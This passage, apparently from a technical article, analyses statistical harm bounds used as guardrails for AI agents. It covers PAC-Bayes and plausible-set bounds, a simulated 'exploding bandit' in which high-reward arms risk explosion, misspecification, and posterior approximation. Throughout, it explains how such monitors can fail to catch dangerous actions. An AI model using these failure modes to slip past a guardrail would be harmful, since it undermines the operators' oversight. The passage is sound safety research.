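| Zero-failure test, 1,000 clean trials | About $\log(1/\delta)/n$ | 0.0030 | 0.0137 |
| Hoeffding, one predictor, 10,000 observations | $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2n}$ | 0.032 | 0.046 |
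| PAC-Bayes, square root | $\log(1/\delta)$ added to the divergence | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| PAC-Bayes, binary KL | $\log(1/\delta)$ added to the divergence | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Ratio of prior to posterior weight, 1,000 clean trials | About $\log(1/\delta)/n$, plus a term without δ | 0.0099 | 0.0205 |
| Weak posterior bound | Multiplied by $1/\delta$ | 2,000 × the largest product | 100 million × the largest product |
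| Plausible set, leading theory at 0.5 | More theories enter the set | At most about 1,400 theories | At most about 70 million theories |

Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the logarithm of 1/δ from 3.0 to 13.8, an increase of 10.8 nats. PAC-Bayes divides this increase by the number of observations, so here it adds only 0.001 to the right-hand side of the binary KL bound. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) reserve the term "high probability" for bounds that depend on 1/δ only through its logarithm, which excludes the weak posterior bound.

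The 10.8 nats matter most when a bound's other terms are small. The zero-failure bound has no divergence term, so it becomes 4.6 times as high. The first network that Dziugaite and Roy certified had a divergence of 5,144 nats, so million-to-one confidence would barely change its bound of 16.1%. A very high stated confidence therefore doesn't show that a bound is tight.

Because the failure probability enters the bound through a logarithm, a developer can also try many training settings without loosening the bound much. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues tried 42 combinations of settings and divided their failure probabilities by 42 to keep the guarantee valid. This adds $\log 42 = 3.7$ nats. In the table's example, it would raise the binary KL bound from 0.0479 to 0.0485.

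Making a bound hold at every sample size also loosens it only slightly. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give sample size $n$ a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. At 10,000 observations, this adds 18.9 nats to $\ln(1/\delta)$ and raises the square-root bound from 0.094 to 0.100. For the binary KL form, they point to a time-uniform version in which $\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$ replaces the factor $2\sqrt{n}$. At 10,000 observations, the new factor is 177 instead of 200, so the time-uniform bound is no looser than the one in the table.

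Some guarantees contain no δ. Alquier, for example, gives a PAC-Bayes bound on the true risk averaged over all possible datasets. One can apply Markov's inequality to get a bound for a single dataset, but this multiplies the bound by 1/δ. If the average is at most 0.04, the bound for one dataset is 0.8 at δ = 0.05 and vacuous at δ = 10⁻⁶.

More data can make up for a smaller δ in the zero-failure and PAC-Bayes bounds, but not in the weak posterior bound, because the factor $1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ does not shrink as data accumulates. With δ at one in a million and a prior weight $P(\tau^*)$ of 0.01, that bound is vacuous for any action whose true harm probability is above one in 100 million.

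### How many theories the plausible set can hold

δ affects the plausible-set bound only through the cut-off α, which must be below $\delta P(\tau^*)$ for the guarantee to hold. If the prior weight $P(\tau^*)$ is 0.01, α must be below 0.0005 for δ = 0.05 and below 0.00000001 for δ = 0.000001. A lower cut-off lets more theories into the set, which can raise the bound because the bound is the highest forecast among them.

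Bengio and colleagues' proof that the set is finite also gives an upper bound on its size. Let $w_n$ be the posterior weight of the theory ranked $n$ and $S_n$ the combined weight of the top $n$ theories.

1. A theory is in the set if $w_n \ge \alpha S_n$. If one theory fails this test, every theory ranked below it fails too, because it weighs no more and faces a larger sum. The set therefore consists of the top $N$ theories for some $N$.
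2. Since $w_n = S_n - S_{n-1}$, the test is the same as $S_n \ge S_{n-1}/(1-\alpha)$. Each new member multiplies the combined weight by at least $1/(1-\alpha)$.
3. The combined weight starts at $w_1$ and cannot exceed 1, so $w_1/(1-\alpha)^{N-1} \le 1$.

Taking logarithms gives

$$N \le 1 + \frac{\log(1/w_1)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \approx 1 + \frac{\log(1/w_1)}{\alpha}$$

If the leading theory has half the weight, the cap is about 1,400 theories when δ = 0.05 and about 70 million when δ is one in a million.

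The real maximum is somewhat lower than that argument gives, because weights fall with rank. Every member weighs at least as much as the last one, which weighs at least $\alpha S_N$, so the set has at most $1 + (1-w_1)/\alpha$ members. This gives maximums of about 1,000 and 50 million members. The set reaches that size if the leading theory has half the weight and the others share the rest equally.

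Both caps shrink as the posterior concentrates. If the leading theory has 99.9% of the posterior weight, the set can hold at most about three theories when δ = 0.05 and about 100,000 when δ is one in a million.

### Why the bound jumps

A larger set of theories doesn't always give a higher bound. Adding a million theories that predict little harm leaves the bound unchanged, but adding one that predicts near-certain harm can raise it close to 1. A theory's weight determines only whether it is in the set, and all theories in the set count equally.

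In the pump example, a small increase in confidence loosens the bound abruptly. After eight dry restarts, the cracked-pipe theory has a posterior weight of 0.0065. The three theories started with equal weights, so α is just below δ/3. At δ = 0.02 the cut-off is about 0.0067, which excludes the cracked pipe, and the bound on a burst in frost is 2%. At δ = 0.019 the cut-off is about 0.0063, which includes it, and the bound is 60%. Raising the confidence from 98% to 98.1% thus makes the bound thirty times as high. Allowing only one failure in a million would still leave the bound at 60%, because all three theories are already in the set.

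Higher confidence also requires more observations. Excluding the cracked pipe takes seven dry restarts in a row at δ = 0.05 and 26 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If the pipe is sound and sometimes leaks, each restart adds an average of 0.37 nats to the log odds against the cracked pipe, so the extra 10.8 nats needed at the smaller δ take about 29 more restarts.

The amount of extra data the plausible set needs also grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but it depends on how easily the data separate the theories. Excluding a worn pipe would take about 295 more restarts. No number of these restarts would exclude the brittle pipe, because it behaves like a sound one except in frost.

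### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these trade-offs in a simulation small enough for exact Bayesian calculation. The simulation used a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards it doesn't know. It had ten arms, each with ten features randomly set to on or off. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features that were on, and each actual reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

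The agent could see the features but not the hidden vector. It started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible vectors and updated them after every reward. It favoured arms with a high expected reward but sometimes tried others.

If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at the best arm's expected reward, averaged over random episodes, which is about 4.1. The arms with the highest expected rewards were therefore the most likely to trigger an explosion. They chose this design to imitate cases where the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

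An episode lasted at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail rejected every arm whose estimated harm probability exceeded a threshold $C$, and if it rejected all ten, the episode ended. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails, which used:

- the true harm probability, which a real guardrail could not know;
- the posterior average;
- the rule for i.i.d. data, although its assumptions did not hold;
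- the highest forecast in the plausible set, for various values of α.

The guardrail that used the true probability of harm had almost no deaths when $C$ was small enough, but many at $C = 0.1$. The guardrail that used the posterior average had no deaths at small $C$ and frequent deaths at larger $C$, and it generally earned less reward than the first.

The results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the set contained few theories, so the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent often died. The extra risk increased the reward until, at $C = 0.1$ and high α, early deaths became so common that the reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at larger values of $C$, so deaths and rewards were both low.

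At intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The i.i.d. rule was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α.

### Why the safe settings earned so little

The starting weights help explain the conservatism. Each of the 1,024 theories starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and the guarantee requires α to be below $\delta/1{,}024$. For any α that gives a guarantee, the set therefore contains every theory at the first step. This includes the theory that every feature yields a reward, which determines the highest forecast.

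| Active features of the arm | Highest forecast of an explosion | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 13% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 45% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 81% | 14% |

At $C = 0.1$, the plausible-set guardrail accepts only arms with at most two active features. In about 57% of episodes no such arm exists, so the episode ends before the agent receives any reward. When such an arm exists, its average reward is at most 2, and pulling it provides evidence about at most two of the ten entries in the hidden vector. The agent therefore learns little that would make the other arms acceptable. The posterior average accepts arms with up to four active features, and about 99% of episodes have at least one such arm.

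The i.i.d. rule starts out equally cautious, because with equal weights it selects the theory with the highest forecast.

High confidence did not have this effect in the simulated travel agency of Cohen and colleagues. Their α corresponds to a failure probability of about five in a billion, yet the agent rarely asked the human expert for help. It could learn from the expert's choice whenever it was unsure, while the bandit agent had nobody to ask and learned nothing from an arm that the guardrail rejected.

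### Coverage in the experiment

For the bandit, the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which is 95% for α = 0.00005 and 49% for α = 0.0005. When α is above 1/1,024 (about 0.001), this value is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Bengio and colleagues checked how often the bound held for an agent that chose arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, again for 10,000 episodes. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees. This is possible because the bound still holds after the true theory has left the set if some remaining theory predicts at least as much harm.

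The high overall coverage came from the less dangerous arms. When Bengio and colleagues looked only at arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low if α was large. A likely reason is that an arm is this dangerous only if unusually many of its features add to its reward. Most mistaken theories assume that fewer do, so a small set of theories tends to underestimate the danger.

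Coverage averaged over all actions can be high even when the bound fails for most dangerous ones. Suppose 90% of actions are nearly safe and the other 10% are dangerous. If the bound holds for all the nearly safe actions but fails for 60% of the dangerous ones, it holds 94% of the time overall, yet a guardrail based on it may allow most of the dangerous actions. The theorem rules this out for small α, because its $1-\delta$ guarantee covers all actions and steps jointly.

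### A budget for many actions

The bounds on single actions can be combined into a limit on the risk of a whole series. Suppose a guardrail permits an action only if a time-uniform bound on its harm probability is at most $C$, and the agent takes at most $T$ permitted actions. Then

$$\Pr(\text{any harm}) \le \delta + T\,C$$

Harm can occur in two ways:

1. The bound is false for some permitted action. A time-uniform bound is ever false with probability at most δ, so this contributes at most δ.
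2. The bound is true for the action that causes the harm. The true harm probability of that action, given everything that happened before, was then at most $C$. Adding this up over $T$ actions gives at most $TC$.

The second part does not require the actions to be independent, because the true theory and the record so far determine, before the outcome is known, whether the bound is true. Replacing $TC$ with $1-(1-C)^T$ gives a slightly sharper version.

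The first part requires a time-uniform bound. If each bound held only at its own time step, every action would add another δ, making the total $T(\delta + C)$. With 25 actions and δ = 0.05, $T\delta$ alone would exceed 1.

Suppose an operator accepts a 10% chance of any harm over 25 actions. The table shows some ways to divide this budget and the resulting cap on the plausible set, given a prior weight of 0.01 and a leading theory at 0.5.

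| δ | Largest permitted $C$ | Cap on the plausible set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.0004 | 770 |
| 0.05 | 0.0020 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.00396 | 69,000 |
| One in a million | 0.0040 | 69 million |

Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 nearly doubles the permitted $C$. Reducing it from 0.01 to one in a million raises $C$ by only 11% more, but makes the cap on the set 10,000 times as large. It is therefore reasonable to allocate perhaps a tenth of the budget to δ and the rest to $C$. The best division depends on how many alarming theories lie just below the cut-off.

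A tiny δ helps little when $C$ is large. With $C = 0.1$ and 25 actions, the sharper version limits the chance of any harm to 98% for δ = 0.05 and 93% for δ = 10⁻⁶. Neither limit is much use, and the smaller δ may admit enough theories that predict harm to stop the agent from doing anything. A tiny $C$ also helps little when δ is large, since δ = 0.05 leaves up to a 5% chance of harm however small $C$ is.

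Doubts about the assumptions also limit the value of a tiny δ. If there is a 1% chance that the true theory has less prior weight than the operator assumed, reducing δ far below 0.01 does little to lower the overall risk that the bound fails.

With PAC-Bayes, a small δ is worth having because it loosens the risk bound only slightly, but the remaining risk can still account for most of the chance of harm. Suppose the loss in the earlier example records harm, and the company draws a new predictor for each of 25 future uses. At δ = 0.05, the binary KL bound of 0.048 limits the chance of any harm over those uses to about 76%, including the 5% allowed for the bound failing. At δ = one in a million, the bound rises to 0.050, but the limit on the chance of any harm falls to 72%. To reduce it much further, the company would need a lower risk bound.

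The risk budget needed grows with $T$, although a time-uniform bound counts δ only once. For a million actions, a 10% budget requires $C$ to be below one in 10 million, so every theory in the plausible set would have to predict almost no harm. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping a running total of the bounds on permitted actions and stopping before it exceeds the budget minus δ. The guarantee still holds by the same argument. An action with a bound of 0.00001 then uses only that much of the budget, which leaves room for an occasional riskier action.

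In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues also set two limits: the guardrail's threshold for each prediction, and a threshold for the total increase in the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. They assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and say that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis. The budget $\delta + TC$ has the same limitation because it counts only harm from permitted actions. For example, if a pump cools a reactor, a guardrail that always blocks restarting the pump would use none of the budget but could still cause a disaster.

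## What happens if no theory considered is true?

The Bayesian bounds assume that the true theory is among those considered, which is called realisability. If it is not, the stated confidence no longer applies, and the bound can stay too low however much data the operator collects. PAC-Bayes bounds do not rely on this assumption, but they can fail when a system operates in conditions that differ from those in its data.

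### A fair coin and two wrong theories

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and two wrong theories. One theory gives heads a probability of 80%, the other gives it 20%, and each has a prior weight of one half. The theory that the coin is fair has a prior weight of zero, so Bayes' rule keeps it at zero after any number of flips.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% theory by four, and each tail divides them by four, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no overall trend. Such a walk passes every level, high or low, infinitely often, so the posterior swings between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the odds favour one of the theories by at least a million to one.

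Now suppose heads means harm and $\delta = 0.05$, which puts $\alpha$ just below 0.025. Once tails lead by three, the 80% theory drops out of the plausible set and the bound on harm falls to 20%, although the true probability is 50%. After 100 tosses, there is a 38% chance that the bound is too low. Over a long enough series, it is certain to be too low at some point.

The proof for dependent data fails at its first step. That step requires the likelihood of a rival, divided by the likelihood of the true theory, to grow by a factor that averages at most 1 per observation. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time and the rival predicted 20%, this factor would be 1/4 after a head and 4 after a tail, with an average of $0.8 \times 1/4 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1$. With a fair coin the average is 2.125, so Ville's inequality no longer limits how far the posterior probability of the 80% theory can fall.

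### The closest theory

The two theories about the coin are equally far from the truth in KL divergence. Usually one theory is closer than the rest, and the posterior normally concentrates on it. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) traces this result to Berk in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart later showed that, in smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution, centred on the closest parameter value.

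For example, if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the posterior settles on the 80% theory. If tails means harm, the operator then gets a bound of 20% on the probability of harm when the true probability is 40%. Jewson notes that collecting more data generally cannot remove the effect of a wrong model.

The posterior may also have the wrong width, even if its centre is right. Suppose an assessor averages $n$ measurements whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, but every theory on the list assumes it is 1. With a flat prior, the 95% credible upper bound on the measured quantity falls below the true value 29% of the time, whatever $n$ is.

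### Close overall, wrong about harm

KL divergence measures how well a theory predicts the data as a whole. Rare events contribute little to it, so the closest theory may be badly wrong about harm. Suppose one pump restart in 1,000 happens in frost, and the list contains only theories A and B.

| | Leak, ordinary restart | Burst, restart in frost | Divergence of the truth from it, per restart |
|---|---|---|---|
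| Truth | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Theory A | 10% | 1% | 0.0021 |
| Theory B | 15% | 60% | 0.0109 |

Theory B is right about bursts but slightly wrong about leaks, and leaks are much more common. After 10,000 restarts, theory A is ahead by about 88 nats on average, so theory B left the plausible set long ago and the bound for a restart in frost is 1%. By then, about six of the ten restarts in frost have burst the pipe. An operator who checked the forecasts for frost separately would reject theory A at once, but Bayes' rule only compares how well the two theories explain the whole record.

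*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives an example with a continuous quantity. If all the theories are normal distributions, the closest one has the same mean and standard deviation as the true distribution. But distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can differ greatly in their tails. The probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean is about 2 in a billion for a normal distribution, but can be as high as 1 in 36 for others, which is 14 million times greater. That extreme case would be easy to recognise from data, but a distribution that looks normal in the middle and has somewhat fatter tails would be much harder to spot.

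The posterior can also be too sensitive to rare events, because the log loss has no upper limit. If theory A assigned a burst in frost a probability of one in a billion instead of 1%, its divergence would rise to 0.0118, and the posterior would concentrate on theory B. Jewson describes alternatives to the log loss that limit the influence of outliers. These can make estimates more stable, but they are risky for bounding harm because the outliers may be the harmful events.

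### Bad predictions with unlimited data

The posterior does not always find even the closest theory. Grünwald and Langford prove this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for an infinite list of classifiers, which are predictors that answer yes or no. To apply Bayes' rule, they turn each classifier into a theory by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every input. This assumption is false in their example because some inputs are harder than others.

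Suppose that in an infinite list of classifiers, the best is wrong 20% of the time and each of the others is wrong 30% of the time. The others are always right on easy cases and guess on hard ones, which make up 60% of cases. In 1,000 cases, about 600 are hard, and any one of the others guesses them all correctly with probability about $2^{-600}$. But because the list is infinite, some classifier on it has a perfect record.

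Grünwald and Langford use priors that decline slowly along the list, so the first such lucky classifier has a prior weight of very roughly $2^{-600}$. The best classifier makes about 200 errors, which gives it a likelihood of about $2^{-722}$. The posterior therefore puts far more weight on the lucky classifier. With more data, that classifier makes errors, but by then another one further down the list has made none. The posterior keeps most of its weight on inferior classifiers forever, even if the best one started with nearly all the prior weight.

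In this construction, the error rate can be as high as 36% when the best classifier's error rate is 20%. The failure requires an infinitely rich set of classifiers. Grünwald and Langford also concede that statisticians have mostly used this way of turning classifiers into theories when the classifiers output numbers rather than yes-or-no answers.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary regression. They predicted a number from up to 50 variables, only four of which mattered. Every theory assumed equal noise at every data point, but half the points had no noise and the rest had noise with twice the average variance. The noiseless points lay exactly on the correct line, so one might expect them to help.

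In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the posterior put its weight on needlessly complicated theories. Over the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best theory, and its predictions were less accurate than it implied. It eventually recovered, but more slowly when there were 100 variables. With a correct noise model, the same method worked very well.

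The posterior average mixes many theories, and the mixture can have a lower log loss than any single theory on the list. When the true theory is listed, the average is unlikely ever to beat it by much, a result known as the "no-hypercompression inequality". But when no theory on the list is true, the average can repeatedly beat the theory closest to the truth, and each time it does, that theory loses weight.

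### Tempering the likelihood

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, called the *learning rate*:

$$P_\eta(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)^{\eta}$$

The result is a *tempered posterior*, which changes more slowly as data arrive. The SafeBayes method tries a range of learning rates and picks the one for which theories drawn from the posterior best predicted each next observation. In one experiment it picked a learning rate of about 0.4. With tempering, the regression needed only about twice as much data as it did under a correct noise model, which is reasonable because half the points carried little information.

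The coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows why tempering can work. Each toss multiplies the likelihood ratio of the 20% theory to the 80% theory by an average of $0.6 \times 1/4 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.75$. Since $4^{0.29}$ is about 1.5, a learning rate of 0.29 reduces the average factor to $0.6/1.5 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1$. Ville's inequality then applies again and keeps the weight of the 80% theory above a floor. But that theory still gives tails a probability of 20%, although the true probability is 40%.

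The plausible-set bound still holds under tempering if the true theory is on the list, because a ratio that averages at most 1 still does so after being raised to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. However, excluding a false theory takes about $1/\eta$ times as much data.

Tempering has limited benefits, though. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that tempered and ordinary posteriors, if they converge, concentrate on the same theories even when the model is wrong. In the frost example, a learning rate of 0.4 would cut theory A's lead from 88 nats to 35, still more than enough to exclude theory B.

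McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that tempering has almost no effect on predictions once the sample is moderately large and the posterior has concentrated. They add that tempering cannot correct miscalibration caused by a wrong model. The right learning rate may also be hard to find. One proposed method chooses it by comparing the data with the posterior's predictions, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check cannot distinguish between learning rates in the standard Gaussian linear model.

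### Small changes to the model

Every model is somewhat wrong, and Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan prove that, for continuous data, even small errors in a model can cause large mistakes. They measure the distance between two models by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the models assign to the same event. Two analysts whose models are arbitrarily close by this measure can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much of it there is.

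*Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (Wallstrom and Higdon, 2013) explains how such a reversal works. The paper takes a family of bell-like curves between 0 and 1, each a theory with a different mean, and four observations between 0.15 and 0.40. The posterior estimate of the mean is 0.26, close to the true value of 0.30. The paper then cuts a tiny notch at each of the four observed points in every curve with a mean below 0.99. The notches barely change these curves, but the curves now give the data zero probability. Only curves with means above 0.99 remain possible, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1, even though those curves give four values this low a probability of about $10^{-38}$.

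Wallstrom and Higdon object that nobody would propose such a model, because one has to see the data to know where to put the notches. Evans, in a review for *Mathematical Reviews*, also points out that the result depends on the class of priors and on how one measures robustness. The statistician Larry Wasserman (2013), however, wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, four months after Wallstrom and Higdon's reply, that these challenges remained unanswered.

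In a 2015 update to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel say they wanted to find out what standard sensitivity analysis implies when an analyst knows only finitely many facts about the distribution. Inference is robust if the possible priors form a finite-dimensional family, but it can be as fragile as possible if the priors only have to satisfy finitely many constraints. In *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), they write that the problem does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

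The objection about notches is convincing for an analyst who chose a model before seeing the data. But the theorem still shows that an operator can't make a bound on harm robust to small errors by taking the highest forecast over every model within a small total variation distance of the listed ones. With continuous data, that set always includes models with notches in the worst places, so the bound would be vacuous. A useful safety margin has to exclude such models, which requires further assumptions.

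### How much weight the truth needs

Even if the true theory is on the list, setting $\alpha$ below $\delta P(\tau^*)$ requires a lower limit on that theory's prior weight. A *description-length prior* offers a systematic way to choose the limit. It gives a weight of about $2^{-L}$ to a theory that takes $L$ bits to write down in some fixed language. Every theory that can be written down then has positive weight, and an upper limit on the true theory's length gives a lower limit on its weight. If the operator assumes that the true theory of the pump takes at most 100 bits, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05 \times 2^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-32}$.

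Such a small number requires fewer extra restarts than one might expect. Suppose the sound and cracked-pipe theories have equally long descriptions and the pipe is sound. The log odds must then reach about 72 nats to exclude the cracked-pipe theory. At 0.37 nats per ordinary restart, this takes about 200 restarts on average, compared with 11 when the list had only three equally weighted theories. Each further bit allowed for the truth adds about two restarts.

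However, every theory's weight depends on the choice of language, and a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. As with the brittle pipe, ordinary restarts also cannot rule out a theory that predicts disaster only in frost.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues used *conservative Bayesian inference* for autonomous vehicles. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their co-authors developed this method for safety-critical systems. It finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with the assessor's few statements could produce.

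Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that a system has no dangerous fault, meaning that its harm probability $p$ is zero. The assessor says nothing about how the other 10% is distributed, and the system then passes 1,000 independent trials. If a faulty system would cause harm with probability $x$ on each use, the probability of harm on the next use is

$$\frac{0.1\,x\,(1-x)^{1000}}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-x)^{1000}}$$

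A fault with a large $x$ would almost certainly have been detected in the trials, while one with a very small $x$ is unlikely to cause harm next time. The worst value is in between, at about $x = 0.001$, where the formula gives 0.000039. No prior that satisfies the 90% statement gives a higher probability. An assessor who spread the remaining 10% evenly between 0 and 1 would get 0.00000011, about 350 times lower.

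As before, the result is only as reliable as the 90% figure. It is also an average over what the assessor considers possible. If the system has a fault with $x = 0.001$, it passes all the trials 37% of the time, and in those cases its true harm probability is about 26 times the bound.

### Is the assumption circular?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on Bengio and colleagues' bounds, argues that realisability assumes what the guarantee was supposed to establish. Checking it for an AI system that operates in many domains would mean verifying that one of the system's theories describes the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm, which the note argues is the original safety problem restated.

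A defender of realisability can reply that nobody has to know which theory is true. The prior only has to be broad enough to give the true theory a small weight, which updating on the data then raises. Realisability also doesn't imply that any action is safe. If the pipe is cracked, the list of pump theories can still include the true one, and the operator then gets a warning from the bound.

The reply works well for simple systems, where a few hundred bits may be enough to describe everything that matters, but it is much weaker for the open-ended settings the note addresses. At two restarts per bit, excluding the cracked pipe would take about two million restarts if the true theory were a million bits long. No dataset can show that the truth is on the list, so confidence in realisability has to come from engineering or scientific knowledge. The bound therefore replaces a question about harm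 with a question about realisability, which may or may not be easier to answer.

The note also claims that the guarantee has no approximate version when realisability fails. This is too pessimistic for short records. Suppose a listed theory is slightly wrong, but the true probability of each observation, given the past, is never more than $1+\varepsilon$ times the probability that this theory gives it. Any event in the first $T$ observations is then at most $(1+\varepsilon)^T$ times as likely in reality as under the theory. The plausible set therefore loses this theory during that time with probability at most

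$$(1+\varepsilon)^T\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the failure probability calculated as if the theory were true. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 observations, an error of 0.1% per observation raises the limit to 14%, which may still be useful. An error of 1% makes it vacuous. The bound on harm also requires the theory's forecast of harm to be accurate in the context at hand.

Much of the difficulty arises because a single theory has to be right about everything. In the frost example, theory B forecast the harm correctly but was excluded because of a small error about leaks. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial explanations, similar to the cautionary stories people tell about what might go wrong without describing the whole world.

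### What PAC-Bayes keeps and what it loses

PAC-Bayes bounds hold whether or not any predictor is correct. In Grünwald and Langford's example, the weighted union bound, which they call the Occam's Razor bound, leads to the right choice where Bayes' rule fails. Suppose the best classifier has a prior weight of one half. After 1,000 cases, its 95% bound is

$$0.20 + \sqrt{\frac{\log 2 + \log 20}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.24$$

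The lucky classifier makes no errors on the sample, but its prior weight of about $2^{-600}$ gives it a bound of 0.46. Choosing the lowest bound therefore selects the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove that, given a large enough sample, this method achieves an error rate as close as one likes to the lowest on the list, with a failure probability that shrinks as the sample grows.

The true risk, as Alquier defines it, is an average over the distribution that produced the data, so the theorem does not apply if conditions change after the sample was taken. The company may cause such a change by using its predictor to decide which pumps to restart, because the pumps it restarts will then differ from those in its records.

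If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the risk can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Suppose a company has a PAC-Bayes bound of 4.8% on its rate of harm, from data in which 1% of restarts took place in frost. It then moves to a colder region, where 20% of restarts take place in frost, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 0.19, so the bound rises to 23.8%. If the pipes in the new region are also older, the distance may be much larger, and the company cannot tell from the old data how much larger.

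The plausible-set bound does not depend on how often frost occurs, but it still requires a listed theory that correctly describes any other change, such as older pipes. For PAC-Bayes, the simplest solution is to test on held-out labelled cases from the new region.

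## What remains of the guarantee when the posterior is only approximated?

With an approximate posterior, the plausible-set bound keeps its stated confidence only if someone can bound the approximation error. Most tests of approximate posteriors measure average error, but an error too small to affect an average can still remove the true theory from the plausible set. A theorem from July 2026 bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous approximation, but the bound depends on two quantities that nobody can compute directly.

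Approximation is necessary because Bayes' rule divides by a sum over all theories. The exploding bandit had ten unknown on-off entries and therefore 1,024 theories, which a computer can check one by one. With 100 entries there would be about $10^{30}$ theories, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

### What each bound requires

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood is easy for a single theory of manageable size. Comparing these products gives the relative weights of any theories the operator has found, but the harm bounds also depend on theories the operator has not found.

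| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Posterior average | The forecasts of the theories that hold most of the weight |
| Rule for i.i.d. data | The theory with the largest product of relative weight and predicted harm |
| Weak posterior bound | The actual size of that product, and so the sum over all theories |
| Plausible set | A ranking by weight, and the highest forecast among all theories above the cut-off |

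Overlooking a theory with a weight of 0.0005 changes the posterior average by at most about 0.0005, but it can lower the plausible-set bound from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Bengio and colleagues (2024) call approximating the plausible set "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone.

Ranking the theories is not the main obstacle. If the operator misses some highly ranked theories, they underestimate the combined weight against which the others are judged. The others then pass the test more easily, which errs on the side of safety.

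The hard part is finding the highest forecast of harm among the plausible theories. If the operator finds a plausible theory that predicts harm with probability 60%, the bound must be at least 60%. But if the search finds no forecast above 2%, the correct bound may still be 60%, because the search may have missed that theory.

### Sampling theories

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* is a standard way to sample from a posterior without computing the full sum. The computer starts with any theory and proposes a small change to it. If the new theory has more weight, the computer moves to it. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. If the proposals are symmetric and can eventually reach every theory, the computer in the long run visits each theory in proportion to its posterior weight.

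These samples give a good estimate of the posterior average but are a poor way to find theories with low posterior weight. A 95% chance of finding a theory of posterior weight $w$ requires about $3/w$ independent samples, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, its posterior weight could fall to 0.0005, and finding it would take about 6,000 samples. With the 100-bit description-length prior, finding it could take more than $10^{31}$ samples.

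A directed search can do better. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low "temperature", which favours the best candidates more strongly. For the i.i.d. rule, the computer could sample theories in proportion to the product of weight and harm, raised to a power. After four dry restarts of the pump, this method picks the cracked-pipe theory 72% of the time at power 1 and 99.7% at power 4. But with many theories, the computer can get stuck among similar ones and never reach a very different, alarming theory.

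### Training a network to give the posterior

Sampling has to start again for every new dataset. *Amortised inference* instead does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network. The developer draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it, and trains the network to assign a high probability to that theory from the data. After many repetitions, the network can turn a new dataset into approximate posterior weights almost instantly.

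The training loss is usually the log loss, which is lowest on average when the network outputs the exact posterior. The excess loss for a dataset is the KL divergence of the exact posterior from the network's output. Training therefore does little to correct errors in small weights. If a theory's exact weight is 0.0005 and the network outputs 0.0001, with the other weights in the right proportions, the excess loss is only 0.0004 nats.

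A common check is *simulation-based calibration*, the method Cai and colleagues described, which draws parameters from the prior. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass this check, so *From Mice to Trains* (2026) also checks how much the posterior narrows and how well it recovers the true values. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software package for amortised inference, automates such checks.

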